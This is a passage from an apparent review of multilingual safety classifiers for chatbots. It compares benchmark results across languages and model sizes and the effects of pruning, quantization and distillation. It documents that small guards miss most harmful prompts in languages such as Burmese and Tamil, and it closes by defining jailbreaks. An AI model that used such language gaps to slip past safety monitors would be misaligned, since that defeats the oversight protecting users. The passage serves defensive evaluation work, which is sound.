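| PolyGuard | 7 billion | fixed | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 8 billion | fixed | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
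| DynaGuard | 8 billion | set by operator | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | set by operator | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 billion | set by operator | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general-purpose) | 671 billion | set by operator | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Fourteen of the 15 models did worse when everything was in the African language than when everything was in English. The exception was PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier. NeMoGuard had an F1 of 1.4, which means that it missed about 99% of the violations.

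The low scores are only partly due to language, because five of the classifiers learned a fixed list of harms and had to judge conversations by different rules. For example, one policy forbids the assistant from presenting becoming a pastor in Nigeria as a way to get rich quickly. In the conversation that breaks it, the assistant suggests that starting a ministry can be lucrative. Llama Guard's categories cover harms such as violent crime, weapons and self-harm, so it would be right by its own rules to call this conversation safe. This mismatch is probably the main reason it scores only 50.2 in English, where classifiers that accept an operator's policy score between 82 and 97. Its drop from 50.2 to 37.6 is better evidence of a language gap than the 37.6 alone.

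In the African languages, CultureGuard only matches the F1 score of a program that flags everything, and PolyGuard scores lower. Such a program would have an F1 of about 67 because about half of the items are violations. Each question produced one conversation that follows the policy and one that breaks it.

Abdullahi and colleagues report that both classifiers missed more violations in English than in the African languages. CultureGuard's F1 was still 20 points lower in the African languages, so it must have raised many more false alarms there. If exactly half of the items are violations, its false alarm rate was at most about 31% in English and at least about 52% in the African languages. PolyGuard's slightly higher F1 in the African languages may also come from flagging more items overall. An operator who looked only at miss rates would conclude that CultureGuard protects speakers of African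 languages better than speakers of English, but it would be blocking at least half of their harmless conversations.

Error rates varied widely across the ten languages. With an English policy, the models misjudged 19% of the Swahili conversations and 41% of the Ewe ones. With everything translated, the error rate was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja, though the Nyanja test has only 39 items. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that the underlying language models were trained on too little Ewe, and so have more trouble understanding the language than applying the policy.

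### The language of the policy

An operator who serves Hausa speakers can write the policy in English. In UbuntuGuard, 11 of the 15 models did better with an English policy than with a translated one, and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard lost nearly 30 points when the policy was translated too. For these models, the all-African condition shows a larger gap than operators need to face in practice. DynaGuard and Qwen3Guard did better when the policy and the conversation were in the same language, so an operator would have to test both arrangements.

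Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* separates the two effects in another setting. Mozilla.ai wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, each in English and Farsi, and had three chatbots answer them. Three guards then scored each of the 180 answers twice, once against a policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi. Mozilla.ai does not give the guards' sizes, but all three generate an explanation with each score, so none is a small encoder.

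The language of the policy should not have affected the results, but changing it moved Glider's score by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4 in 78 of the 180 cases (43%). GPT-5 nano, which gives only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in about 15% of cases. FlowJudge's score, on a scale from 1 to 5, moved by two points or more in only three cases.

FlowJudge was consistent largely because it gave high scores to nearly everything. A Farsi-speaking member of the team gave GPT-4o's answers an average of 3.93 in English and 3.66 in Farsi. With the English policy, FlowJudge gave them 4.16 and 4.56, so it scored the Farsi answers higher although the human had rated them lower. Glider was stricter than the human in both languages, and its average for GPT-4o fell from 2.2 in English to 1.3 in Farsi, while the human's, converted to the same scale, fell only from 3.06 to 2.93. FlowJudge would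 therefore tend to let more poor answers through in Farsi, and Glider to block more acceptable ones. The study is small, with one human scorer and a single run of FlowJudge and Glider, and Farsi has far more text online than Ewe or Luganda.

Some of the guards' errors had little to do with language. The policies required answers to be factually accurate, and the guards confidently approved legal deadlines and contact details they could not check. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a conference session where 35 participants compared guards with and without tools such as web search on the same answers. The two kinds of guard agreed on 90% of verdicts, partly because one of the models rarely used its tools.

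Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They tested guards that check each step an AI agent is about to take, such as a bank payment, against what the user asked for. They translated the user's request into five languages and left the rest of the record in English. As a control, they made meaningless changes to the spacing of the English request. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating the request into French changed the verdict 1.5 percentage points more often than changing the spacing did. The difference was 4.2 points for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic.

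These effects are small compared with those in UbuntuGuard, which makes sense because the guard could still rely on an English description of what the agent was doing. A classifier checking a message written entirely in Amharic has no English text to rely on.

### Classifiers with a billion parameters or fewer

UbuntuGuard tested no classifier with fewer than 7 billion parameters. The most detailed evidence on small classifiers comes from Southeast Asia. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested a 0.5-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard and a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, along with many larger models. One part of the benchmark contains 600 English prompts from existing safety tests (349 harmful and 251 safe) and their translations into seven languages. Fluent speakers edited every translation to make it sound natural.

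The researchers published F1 scores and false alarm rates. The number of harmful prompts that each classifier caught follows from these:

caught = F1 × (harmful prompts + false alarms) / (2 − F1)

In Burmese, for example, the small PolyGuard had an F1 of 0.211 and 33 false alarms, so it caught 45 of the 349 harmful prompts (0.211 × (349 + 33) / (2 − 0.211)). The table lists the miss rate calculated this way, followed by the false alarm rate.

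| Language | PolyGuard, 0.5 billion | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% / 33% | 27% / 12% | 21% / 12% |
| Vietnamese | 18% / 28% | 35% / 11% | 26% / 12% |
| Indonesian | 21% / 32% | 35% / 13% | 27% / 12% |
| Thai | 22% / 35% | 38% / 11% | 29% / 12% |
| Malay | 24% / 36% | 39% / 12% | 30% / 13% |
| Tagalog | 58% / 22% | 53% / 16% | 29% / 15% |
| Tamil | 66% / 28% | 73% / 8% | 31% / 11% |
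| Burmese | 87% / 13% | 90% / 2% | 43% / 11% |

Both small classifiers miss more harmful prompts in all of these languages than in English. The gap is 8 to 14 percentage points in Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai and Malay, and 26 to 77 points in Tagalog, Tamil and Burmese. The larger Llama Guard has much smaller gaps.

Writing systems explain only part of this pattern. The small classifiers may do so badly in Tamil and Burmese partly because tokenizers fragment text in those scripts. But the classifiers also lag far behind in Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet, and do about as well in Thai, which has its own script, as in Malay. The amount of text available in a language probably matters more, since Thai is well represented on the web.

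Almost all of the harm from these gaps comes from classifiers failing to flag harmful content. They raised fewer false alarms on safe prompts in Tamil and Burmese than in English, so an operator who judged them by user complaints might think they worked especially well in those languages. In Burmese, the small PolyGuard flagged 13% of harmful prompts and 13% of safe ones, so its flags were no help in telling the two apart. It did similarly on chatbots' answers in Burmese, flagging 16% of the harmful ones and 18% of the safe ones.

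A lower threshold would not have helped PolyGuard in Burmese. Tasawong and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance at all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier gets 100, and one that rates prompts at random gets about 58 on this test, because 58% of the prompts are harmful. PolyGuard got 91.3 in English, 66.9 in Tamil and 56.7 in Burmese, which is slightly below random. The small Llama Guard got 71.9 in Burmese, so it still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones better than chance, and a lower threshold could help.

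Llama Guard 3 also does worse in Bengali than in English. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) reports its scores on two English safety datasets and their translations. On the first, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 72.7 in English, 72.1 in French, 67.4 in Hindi and 62.4 in Bengali. On the second, it did slightly better in French than in English but 7 points worse in Bengali. The 8-billion-parameter version scored about 5 points lower in Bengali than in English on both datasets. Bengali has well over 200 million speakers, so even a moderate gap affects many people.

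### What happens when local speakers write the prompts

The prompts in the table were all first written in English. For another part of SEA-SafeguardBench, native speakers chose local subjects, such as festivals, landmarks and public figures, and wrote a safe and a harmful prompt about each, in English and in their own language. The gap between English and Burmese was even wider on these prompts. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard missed 33% of the harmful prompts in English and 99% in Burmese. Of the harmful prompts from Singapore, it missed 45% in English and 96% in Tamil.

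The classifier missed 38% of the harmful prompts in English and 50% in Indonesian, with no false alarms in either language. But its area under the precision-recall curve was nearly the same, at 96.4 in English and 96.1 in Indonesian. It separates harmful from harmless prompts about equally well in both languages but gives lower scores in Indonesian, so a separate threshold for Indonesian should close most of the gap, unlike in Burmese.

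The third part of the benchmark covers behavior that people in a given country consider wrong or offensive. The researchers had a language model write requests for content that encourages such behavior, and four local annotators labelled each request. Classifiers did badly on these requests in English too. Across all the models tested, the average area under the curve was about 36 points lower than on the general prompts, both in English and in the Southeast Asian languages.

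This comparison exaggerates the difference, because only 22% of these requests are harmful, so even random scores would do 36 points worse on them. But the average model still did worse after accounting for this, covering about 70% of the distance between random and perfect scores on the general English prompts and about 40% on the cultural requests. So a classifier may fail to protect people in Myanmar even when they write in fluent English, because it does not recognize what is offensive there.

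The annotators also often disagreed. Some considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe and others did not. When there was no clear majority, the researchers used the label "sensitive". In their main results, they counted sensitive prompts as safe but sensitive answers as harmful. Counting them differently would change every classifier's error rates on this part of the benchmark.

### Small and reversed gaps

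Small classifiers do nearly as well in other well-resourced languages as in English. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, includes a test of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 21 public benchmarks. The model's F1 score was 88.1 on English prompts and 85.5 on prompts in French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. One small model can therefore work in several languages, but these results don't show whether it would work in Hausa or Burmese.

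Some guards reportedly score better in a lower-resource language than in a higher-resource one. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) report several such cases in *Lost in Localization*. They built RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, from 1,341 messages in Singlish, a variety of English that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Many of the messages came from local web forums, and about a fifth came from language models instructed to write messages that would fool existing guards. Three language models labelled the messages by majority vote, and a fourth translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Chua and colleagues then tested 13 guards, and the table shows some of the F1 scores.

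| Guard | Parameters | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |

WildGuard's results fit the expected pattern, but Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil than in Singlish. The small DuoGuard did about equally badly in both. The 0.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard had an F1 of 75.7 in Chinese and averaged about 44 in the other three languages.

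These F1 scores favor guards that flag many messages. In RabakBench, 76.6% of the messages are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87, higher than any guard in the table achieved in any language. A guard that flags messages more readily in Tamil will therefore usually score higher in Tamil, even if it can no longer distinguish harmful messages from safe ones.

This is probably what happened with Llama Guard 4. In the general part of SEA-SafeguardBench, it flagged 9% of safe prompts in English and 45% in Tamil, and its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 92.6 to 76.2. Tamil speakers would have more of their harmless messages blocked, but the higher F1 in RabakBench would make this look like better protection. Qwen3Guard's advantage in Tamil may also come partly from flagging more safe messages, since Chua and colleagues counted its "controversial"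 verdicts as harmful. In SEA-SafeguardBench, its 8-billion-parameter version did slightly worse in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, with an average area under the curve of 90.6 against 94.1.

RabakBench also has no standard English version, so its gaps between languages are relative to Singlish, which is itself hard for most guards. DuoGuard averages 74.9 on standard English benchmarks but scores 42.3 on RabakBench's Singlish messages. That drop reflects the dialect, but also RabakBench's different list of harms and its use of messages designed to fool guards.

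Even the labels are open to dispute. Chua and colleagues criticize guards for treating a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the metro tracks as a sign of suicide risk, when local annotators recognize it as frustration. But the instructions Chua and colleagues gave the labelling models include a sentence with this phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts. If those models followed the instructions, a guard that understood the phrase as the local annotators do would be marked wrong.

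*AfriGuard* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for small classifiers in low-resource languages. It trained AfroXLMR, a 270-million-parameter encoder adapted to African languages, on safety examples in English and African languages. In ten African languages, it found the trained model competitive with ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter guard, both at separating safe from unsafe text and at identifying the kind of harm.

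However, ShieldGemma is a weak baseline. On the general prompts of SEA-SafeguardBench, the same 9-billion-parameter version missed 43% of harmful prompts in English and 79% in Burmese at its usual threshold. Matching it shows that a small classifier can do as well as a much larger one in these languages, but both could still protect Hausa speakers poorly.

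## Does a larger classifier close the gap, and does compression widen it?

If small classifiers do badly in some languages because they have too few parameters, a larger classifier trained on the same data should improve most in those languages. It might instead improve equally in every language, leaving the gap as wide as before. Longpre and colleagues' scaling formula doesn't settle which to expect, because its term for model size also applies to English. Few tests change only the classifier's size, since developers often change the base model or the training data too. In most available comparisons the gap narrows as the classifier grows, but in one of the most closely matched it hardly changes.

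### Two sizes of HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a generative prompt classifier from the company that later released HaloGuard 2.0. The classifier comes in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, both based on Qwen3.5 models. The developers fine-tuned both versions with the same main settings, using three passes over the same 1,227,290 examples in 46 languages.

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8 billion | False alarms, 4 billion | Misses, 0.8 billion | Misses, 4 billion |
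|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 12.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

The test's "Indic" group almost certainly contains only Hindi, and its "Southeast Asian" group only Thai, although the training data includes eight Indic and six Southeast Asian languages. The published averages over all groups match if each group is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language test in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. For the smaller version, this weighting gives an average false alarm rate of 23.9%, exactly as published, while a plain average of the six groups would be 35.8%. The average F1 scores, 86.1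 and 88.0, are also the same as those the developers report for PolyGuardPrompts. The developers treat the table as a separate internal test and call the agreement reassuring, but the two are more likely the same test.

The developers compare these rates with the smaller version's false alarm rate of only 4.3% on a different set of English tests, which makes every other language look much worse than English. Compared with its English rate in the same table, the smaller version's false alarm rate is about the same in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, lower in the European languages, and clearly higher only in Hindi and Thai.

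The larger version raised fewer false alarms in all groups. Its false alarm rate was lower by 6.0 percentage points in English, 7.8 in Hindi and 10.1 in Thai, so the gap in false alarms narrowed slightly. But the larger version also missed more harmful prompts in Hindi and Thai, while its miss rate in English was the same. It may flag fewer prompts in those languages without being any better at telling which are harmful.

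The bell curves used earlier to explain thresholds offer a way to check. If the curves for safe and harmful prompts again have equal width, the distance between them, in standard deviations, is:

separation = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For the smaller version in Hindi, the separation is z(0.942) − z(0.685) = 1.57 − 0.48 = 1.09. For the larger version, it is 1.05. The separation rises from 1.04 to 1.11 in Thai and from about 3.5 to 3.7 in English. By this estimate, the larger version, with five times as many parameters, is no better at recognizing harm in Hindi and barely better in Thai.

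A separate threshold for Hindi would not solve the problem either, because lowering the larger version's false alarm rate in Hindi to the English rate of 16% would mean letting through nearly half of the harmful prompts. The Hindi F1 scores, 66.2 for the smaller version and 67.0 for the larger, are less reassuring than they look. The published rates imply that about 43% of the prompts are harmful, so a program that flagged every prompt would score about 60.

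The English results also call for some caution. The English prompts in PolyGuardPrompts come from the test set of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports F1 scores of 95.9 and 96.2 on that test set, compared with 87.1 and 90.3 for English in the table by language. The two evaluations probably used different thresholds or labels. That difference would not explain why Hindi and Thai scored so much lower than Arabic or Korean in the same table.

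### Why Hindi and Thai?

HaloGuard's developers blame the gap on the training data, where harmful prompts make up only 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, against 45.4% of the English data. But the classifier works much better in the other language groups, whose data contain even smaller shares of harmful prompts.

| Training group | Harmful share of its data | Average share of all data per language | False alarms, 0.8 billion |
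|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| European | 26.7% | 1.3% | 16.2% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 1.4% | 22.9% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 1.3% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 1.4% | 62.7% |
| English | 45.4% | 37.3% | 22.1% |

A shortage of training data overall is not an obvious explanation either, since the average Indic language has about as much as the average European one. These are group averages, though, and the amounts for Hindi and Thai could differ.

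A shortage of harmful examples in a language should also cause the opposite error. The classifier learns that messages in that language are usually safe, so it should miss more harm and raise fewer false alarms. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the proportion of safe examples from an even split made the classifier more permissive, and it passed some borderline prompts that it had previously flagged.

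HaloGuard's development history is consistent with this. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The developers fixed this by also translating a harmless counterpart of each harmful prompt, on the same subject and with similar vocabulary. When they later let the translated safe examples grow to about two thirds of the data, the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts in English.

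The developers also mention that their translation models sometimes refused to translate harmful prompts, which typically removed 5% to 20% of them in each language. Losing harmful examples should also make a classifier more permissive, so the false alarms in Hindi and Thai remain unexplained. The harmless examples in those languages may have been poor or unlike the test prompts, but the published proportions cannot show that.

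Bad translations in the test are another possible but unlikely cause. In *PolyGuard*, which introduced PolyGuardPrompts, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) hired three speakers of each language to rate each of 50 translated items from their training and test data. Hindi had the highest average rating of all 16 languages, at 84.7 out of 100. Thai scored 78.9, slightly below the average of 81.2. Japanese had the lowest rating, 76.4, yet HaloGuard does not raise unusually many false alarms in the group that includes Japanese.

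HaloGuard's larger version has an F1 score of 67.0 in Hindi and 68.4 in Thai, and other classifiers do much better on the same prompts. *YuFeng-XGuard* gives separate F1 scores for nine of the 17 languages and only an average for the other eight, which include Hindi and Thai. For its 0.6-billion-parameter version, that average is 84.9, and the highest separately reported score outside English is 86.2, in Russian. If none of the other six languages in the average scored higher than Russian, Hindi and Thai must average at least 81. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 70 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 81 for the 4-billion one, with "controversial" counted as harmful.

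Classifiers can also do well in Hindi on other tests. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for Indic languages, reports that the guard classified about 84% of Hindi prompts correctly in its own test. HaloGuard's error rates on PolyGuardPrompts imply that the smaller version classified 59% of Hindi prompts correctly and the larger one 61%, while calling every prompt safe would give 57%. The tests differ, but the IndicGuard result shows that a classifier's accuracy in Hindi doesn't have to be this close to guessing.

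HaloGuard 2.0 also has this weakness, even though Lenin and colleagues trained its multilingual version on different data, which Kumar and colleagues had built for PolyGuard. The classifier checks answers instead of prompts, and its F1 averages 83.1 across 17 languages but is only 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi. It misses 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. The first HaloGuard's main problem in Hindi was false alarms, so the two classifiers fail somewhat differently. They share a base model family and a developer, and either could be the cause.

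HaloGuard is therefore weak evidence about whether size helps with low-resource languages. It shows that a larger model doesn't automatically fix whatever went wrong in training. Hindi and Thai also have far more text online than most languages. The training data covers seven African languages, including Swahili and Somali, but PolyGuardPrompts covers none of them, so the comparison cannot show whether the larger version protects their speakers better.

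### Classifiers whose gap narrowed

PolyGuard provides a better test of the effect of size. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on the same 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. The table shows both models' F1 scores on other datasets in English and several other languages.

| Test | 0.5 billion: English | 0.5 billion: other languages | 7 billion: English | 7 billion: other languages |
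|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 92.3 | 71.6 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| MultiJail | 94.4 | 73.6 | 93.9 | 86.4 |
| Aegis, translated | 84.7 | 72.9 | 87.9 | 83.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation, translated | 69.3 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| XSafety | 70.3 | 33.2 | 72.1 | 35.3 |

On RTP-LX and MultiJail, the smaller model was slightly better in English, but the larger one scored 12 to 13 points higher in the other languages. This reduced the gap between English and the other languages from about 21 points to 8. An operator who tested only in English would conclude that the smaller classifier was no worse. On the translated version of Aegis, a set of harmful and safe prompts, the gap also fell, from 11.8 points to 4.9.

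The larger model also did better on code-switching, where people mix languages in one message. Its F1 on a set of such prompts was 88.6, compared with 84.1 for the small model. Both scored about 94 on English versions of the prompts.

Size made little difference to the gap on the other two tests. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, scores in English and in the other languages both rose by 5 to 7 points. On XSafety, the gap stayed at about 37 points. All 11 classifiers and moderation services that Kumar and colleagues tested, including Google's and OpenAI's services, had F1 scores below 45 in XSafety's non-English languages. This may be due to the test itself, such as its labels, which GPT-4o assigned.

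The Qwen Team's results show the same narrowing of the gap across three sizes of Qwen3Guard. The table gives the models' F1 scores on RTP-LX in strict mode, which counts "controversial" verdicts as harmful.

| Language | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Russian | 85.7 | 90.7 | 91.9 |
| Chinese | 85.2 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| Korean | 77.1 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
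| Arabic | 75.7 | 84.8 | 88.4 |
| Indonesian | 68.2 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| 30 other languages, average | 72.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

English gained less than 2 points from the smallest version to the largest, while the 30 other languages gained nearly 12 on average. The gap between English and that average fell from 18.0 points to 11.8 and then to 8.2. Most of the 30 languages had few or no safety examples in training. Together, the languages without their own entry in the Qwen Team's data table made up about 5% of the 1.19 million examples, so the classifier's performance in them depended mainly on its base model's existing ability in those languages. The larger base models were probably better at them.

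Indonesian doesn't fit this explanation. It made up over 5% of the training data, more than Russian or Arabic, but had the lowest score of the ten languages listed separately, and its gap with English was still 17 points at the largest size. As with XSafety, the test itself may explain part of the gap. *YuFeng-XGuard* and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* give only an average for the remaining languages, so their averages could hide a few very poor results.

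How much a larger model helps also depends on the threshold. In loose mode, the smallest version's F1 was 73.9 in English and 37.5 in the 30 languages. The largest version scored 74.8 and 43.9, so the gap was still 31 points. Switching to strict mode can only add flags, and it raised the smallest version's F1 in the 30 languages by almost 35 points. The model must therefore have labelled many harmful prompts "controversial". An operator who uses loose mode will miss these, and a larger version recovers only a few.

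The gap is smaller on PolyGuardPrompts, whose languages are mostly well resourced. In figures from *YuFeng-XGuard*, the gap between English and the average of the eight unnamed languages falls from 6.5 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to 3.3 for the 4-billion-parameter version, both in strict mode. In the Qwen Team's tests on chatbots' answers in the same 17 languages, the gap was 2.9 points for the smallest classifier, 1.8 for the middle one and 1.4 for the largest. A larger classifier has little room to narrow the gap where a small one already does almost as well as in English.

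In the Southeast Asian test described above, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had much smaller gaps than the 1-billion-parameter version, and not only because it flagged more. The separation, estimated with the same bell-curve method as for HaloGuard, rose from 1.8 to 2.0 in English and from 0.8 to 1.7 in Tamil. The two versions also have different base models, so size may not be the only cause.

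*SEALGuard* (2025) found the opposite with the same two classifiers. The 1-billion-parameter version caught about 45% of unsafe prompts both in English and in Southeast Asian languages. The 8-billion version caught 58.8% in English and 49.6% in the Southeast Asian languages, a gap of 9 points. The smaller version had no gap mainly because it did poorly in English too, missing more than half of the unsafe prompts. Despite its gap, the larger version protected speakers of the Southeast Asian languages slightly better.

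The remaining evidence also favors larger models, though the effects vary. In Bansal and Mishra's CREST, the gap between English and 11 low-resource languages narrows from 2.2 F1 points at 279 million parameters to 1.6 at 560 million. Larger general-purpose models also did better in the African languages in UbuntuGuard.

A large amount of training data in each language may make size less important. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built classifiers with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters on about 870,000 synthetic examples per language in eight languages, including Tamil and Burmese. On a test of cultural safety, the largest version's scores differed by less than one point between Southeast Asian languages, and the other two versions had similarly small differences. None of the three is small by the usual standard, so the result doesn't show that a model with 0.5 billion parameters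 could use the data equally well.

### How developers compress a classifier

Operators who cannot afford to run a larger classifier may compress one instead. The three main methods are pruning, which removes parts of the model; quantization, which stores its parameters with less precision; and distillation, which trains the model to imitate a larger one. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) used all three to shrink Meta's classifier from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes. The compressed version runs on an ordinary Android phone, where it takes up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token.

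Fedorov and colleagues first pruned the base model. They reduced it from 16 layers to 12, removing the layers that changed their input least. A layer that barely changes its input does little, so the model may work without it. They also cut the number of neurons, which are small units of calculation, in each remaining layer from 8,192 to 6,400, based on how strongly each neuron responded to the training text on average.

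Such averages could put low-resource languages at a disadvantage. Suppose one neuron has an importance score of 4 on Hindi text and 0 on everything else, while another scores 0.1 on all text. If Hindi makes up 1% of the sample, the first neuron's average is 0.04, so pruning would remove it before the second, although it matters far more for Hindi. Developers can reduce this risk by including more Hindi in the sample. They can also recover some of the lost skill by fine-tuning the pruned model, if the fine-tuning data includes Hindi.

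The next step was quantization, which reduced each parameter from 16 bits to 4. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values, from −8 to 7, which the model multiplies by a scale shared by a group of 256 parameters. The scale is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7.5. If the largest is 0.75, the scale is 0.1, so 0.26 becomes 0.3 and 0.04 becomes 0. One large parameter can therefore cause many small ones in its group to be rounded to 0. Fedorov and colleagues fine-tuned the model with this rounding in place so that the other parameters could adjust to it.

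They saved more space in the output layer. A normal language model must be able to produce any of about 128,000 tokens, but this classifier needs only 20, including "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the harm categories. Removing the other outputs cut that layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000. This should not harm any language, because the model keeps its whole input vocabulary and can still read Hindi, although it can no longer write it.

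In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each answer. If the teacher gives a message a 70% chance of being unsafe, the student learns to aim for 70%, not just the label "unsafe", so it can learn which cases are borderline. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard as the teacher raised the compressed model's F1 by 1.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit in Hindi depends on how well the teacher handles Hindi and how many Hindi examples it labels.

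### What compression did to different languages

Early studies of compression reached mixed conclusions. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021), Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker pruned translation models for languages including Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. The pruned models still translated common kinds of sentences well, but quality fell more on rare ones. But pruning sometimes made the models more robust on text very different from the training data. In *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models* (2022), Ogueji and colleagues pruned multilingual BERT while training it to find names in 40 languages. Some amounts of pruning helped low-resource languages. One plausible reason is that a model with fewer parameters is less able to memorize a small training set.

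*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio et al., 2024) found that quantization harmed languages unequally, with those in non-Latin scripts affected worst. Automatic tests also understated the damage. In Japanese, scores fell by an average of 1.7% on automatic tests, but by 16% when people judged the answers to realistic prompts. The study tested models that write answers, where small errors have more chance to build up than in a classifier that outputs a single label.

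Fedorov and colleagues provide more direct evidence about safety classifiers, having tested their compressed model in nine languages on Meta's internal data. The table lists F1, followed by the false alarm rate.

| Language | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | Compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 / 4.0% | 89.9 / 9.0% | 90.4 / 8.4% |
| French | 94.3 / 3.6% | 93.9 / 1.2% | 87.3 / 7.2% |
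| German | 87.7 / 3.2% | 85.1 / 6.0% | 84.7 / 13.5% |
| Italian | 87.3 / 3.8% | 89.7 / 11.1% | 89.7 / 11.1% |
| Spanish | 87.5 / 2.3% | 84.0 / 8.4% | 85.5 / 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 86.0 / 6.0% | 79.8 / 10.8% | 84.4 / 11.2% |
| Hindi | 87.1 / 5.0% | 81.5 / 8.8% | 78.2 / 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 89.0 / 3.4% | 81.9 / 9.9% | 82.5 / 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 91.5 / 4.8% | 87.5 / 8.3% | 83.3 / 12.1% |

In the paper's table, the compressed version beats the ordinary 1-billion-parameter version on both F1 and false alarm rate only in English, although according to the introduction it also does so in five of the eight other languages. In those eight, the false alarm rate never fell, and F1 rose only in Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Their average false alarm rate rose from 8.1% to 10.9%, while the English rate fell slightly. The compressed version is more than twice as likely as the ordinary one to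 block a harmless question in German.

The losses don't closely follow how much text is available in each language. F1 fell by 3.3 points in Hindi and 4.2 in Indonesian, but by 6.6 in French. The average drop was 2.3 points across Hindi, Vietnamese and Indonesian, compared with 0.2 across the five European languages. False alarms rose by about 2.8 percentage points in both groups. Two models have identical Italian results, which may be a copying error.

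The comparison probably makes compression look less harmful than it is. The compressed version was fine-tuned with the larger Llama Guard as its teacher, which may have masked some of the damage from pruning and quantization. The results also don't show which step affected which language. All nine languages have far more text online than Hausa or Burmese.

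## What do non-English jailbreak studies add?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers who study jailbreaks in languages other than English usually send harmful requests to a guarded model and count how often it complies. Their results show how often the guarded model refuses, but not whether a separate classifier would have flagged the requests. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) draw the same distinction in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, but add that refusing and flagging both depend on recognizing harm in the language of the message. Jailbreak studies show operators how far the guarded model can make up for a small classifier's misses.

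### When the guarded model understands more than the classifier

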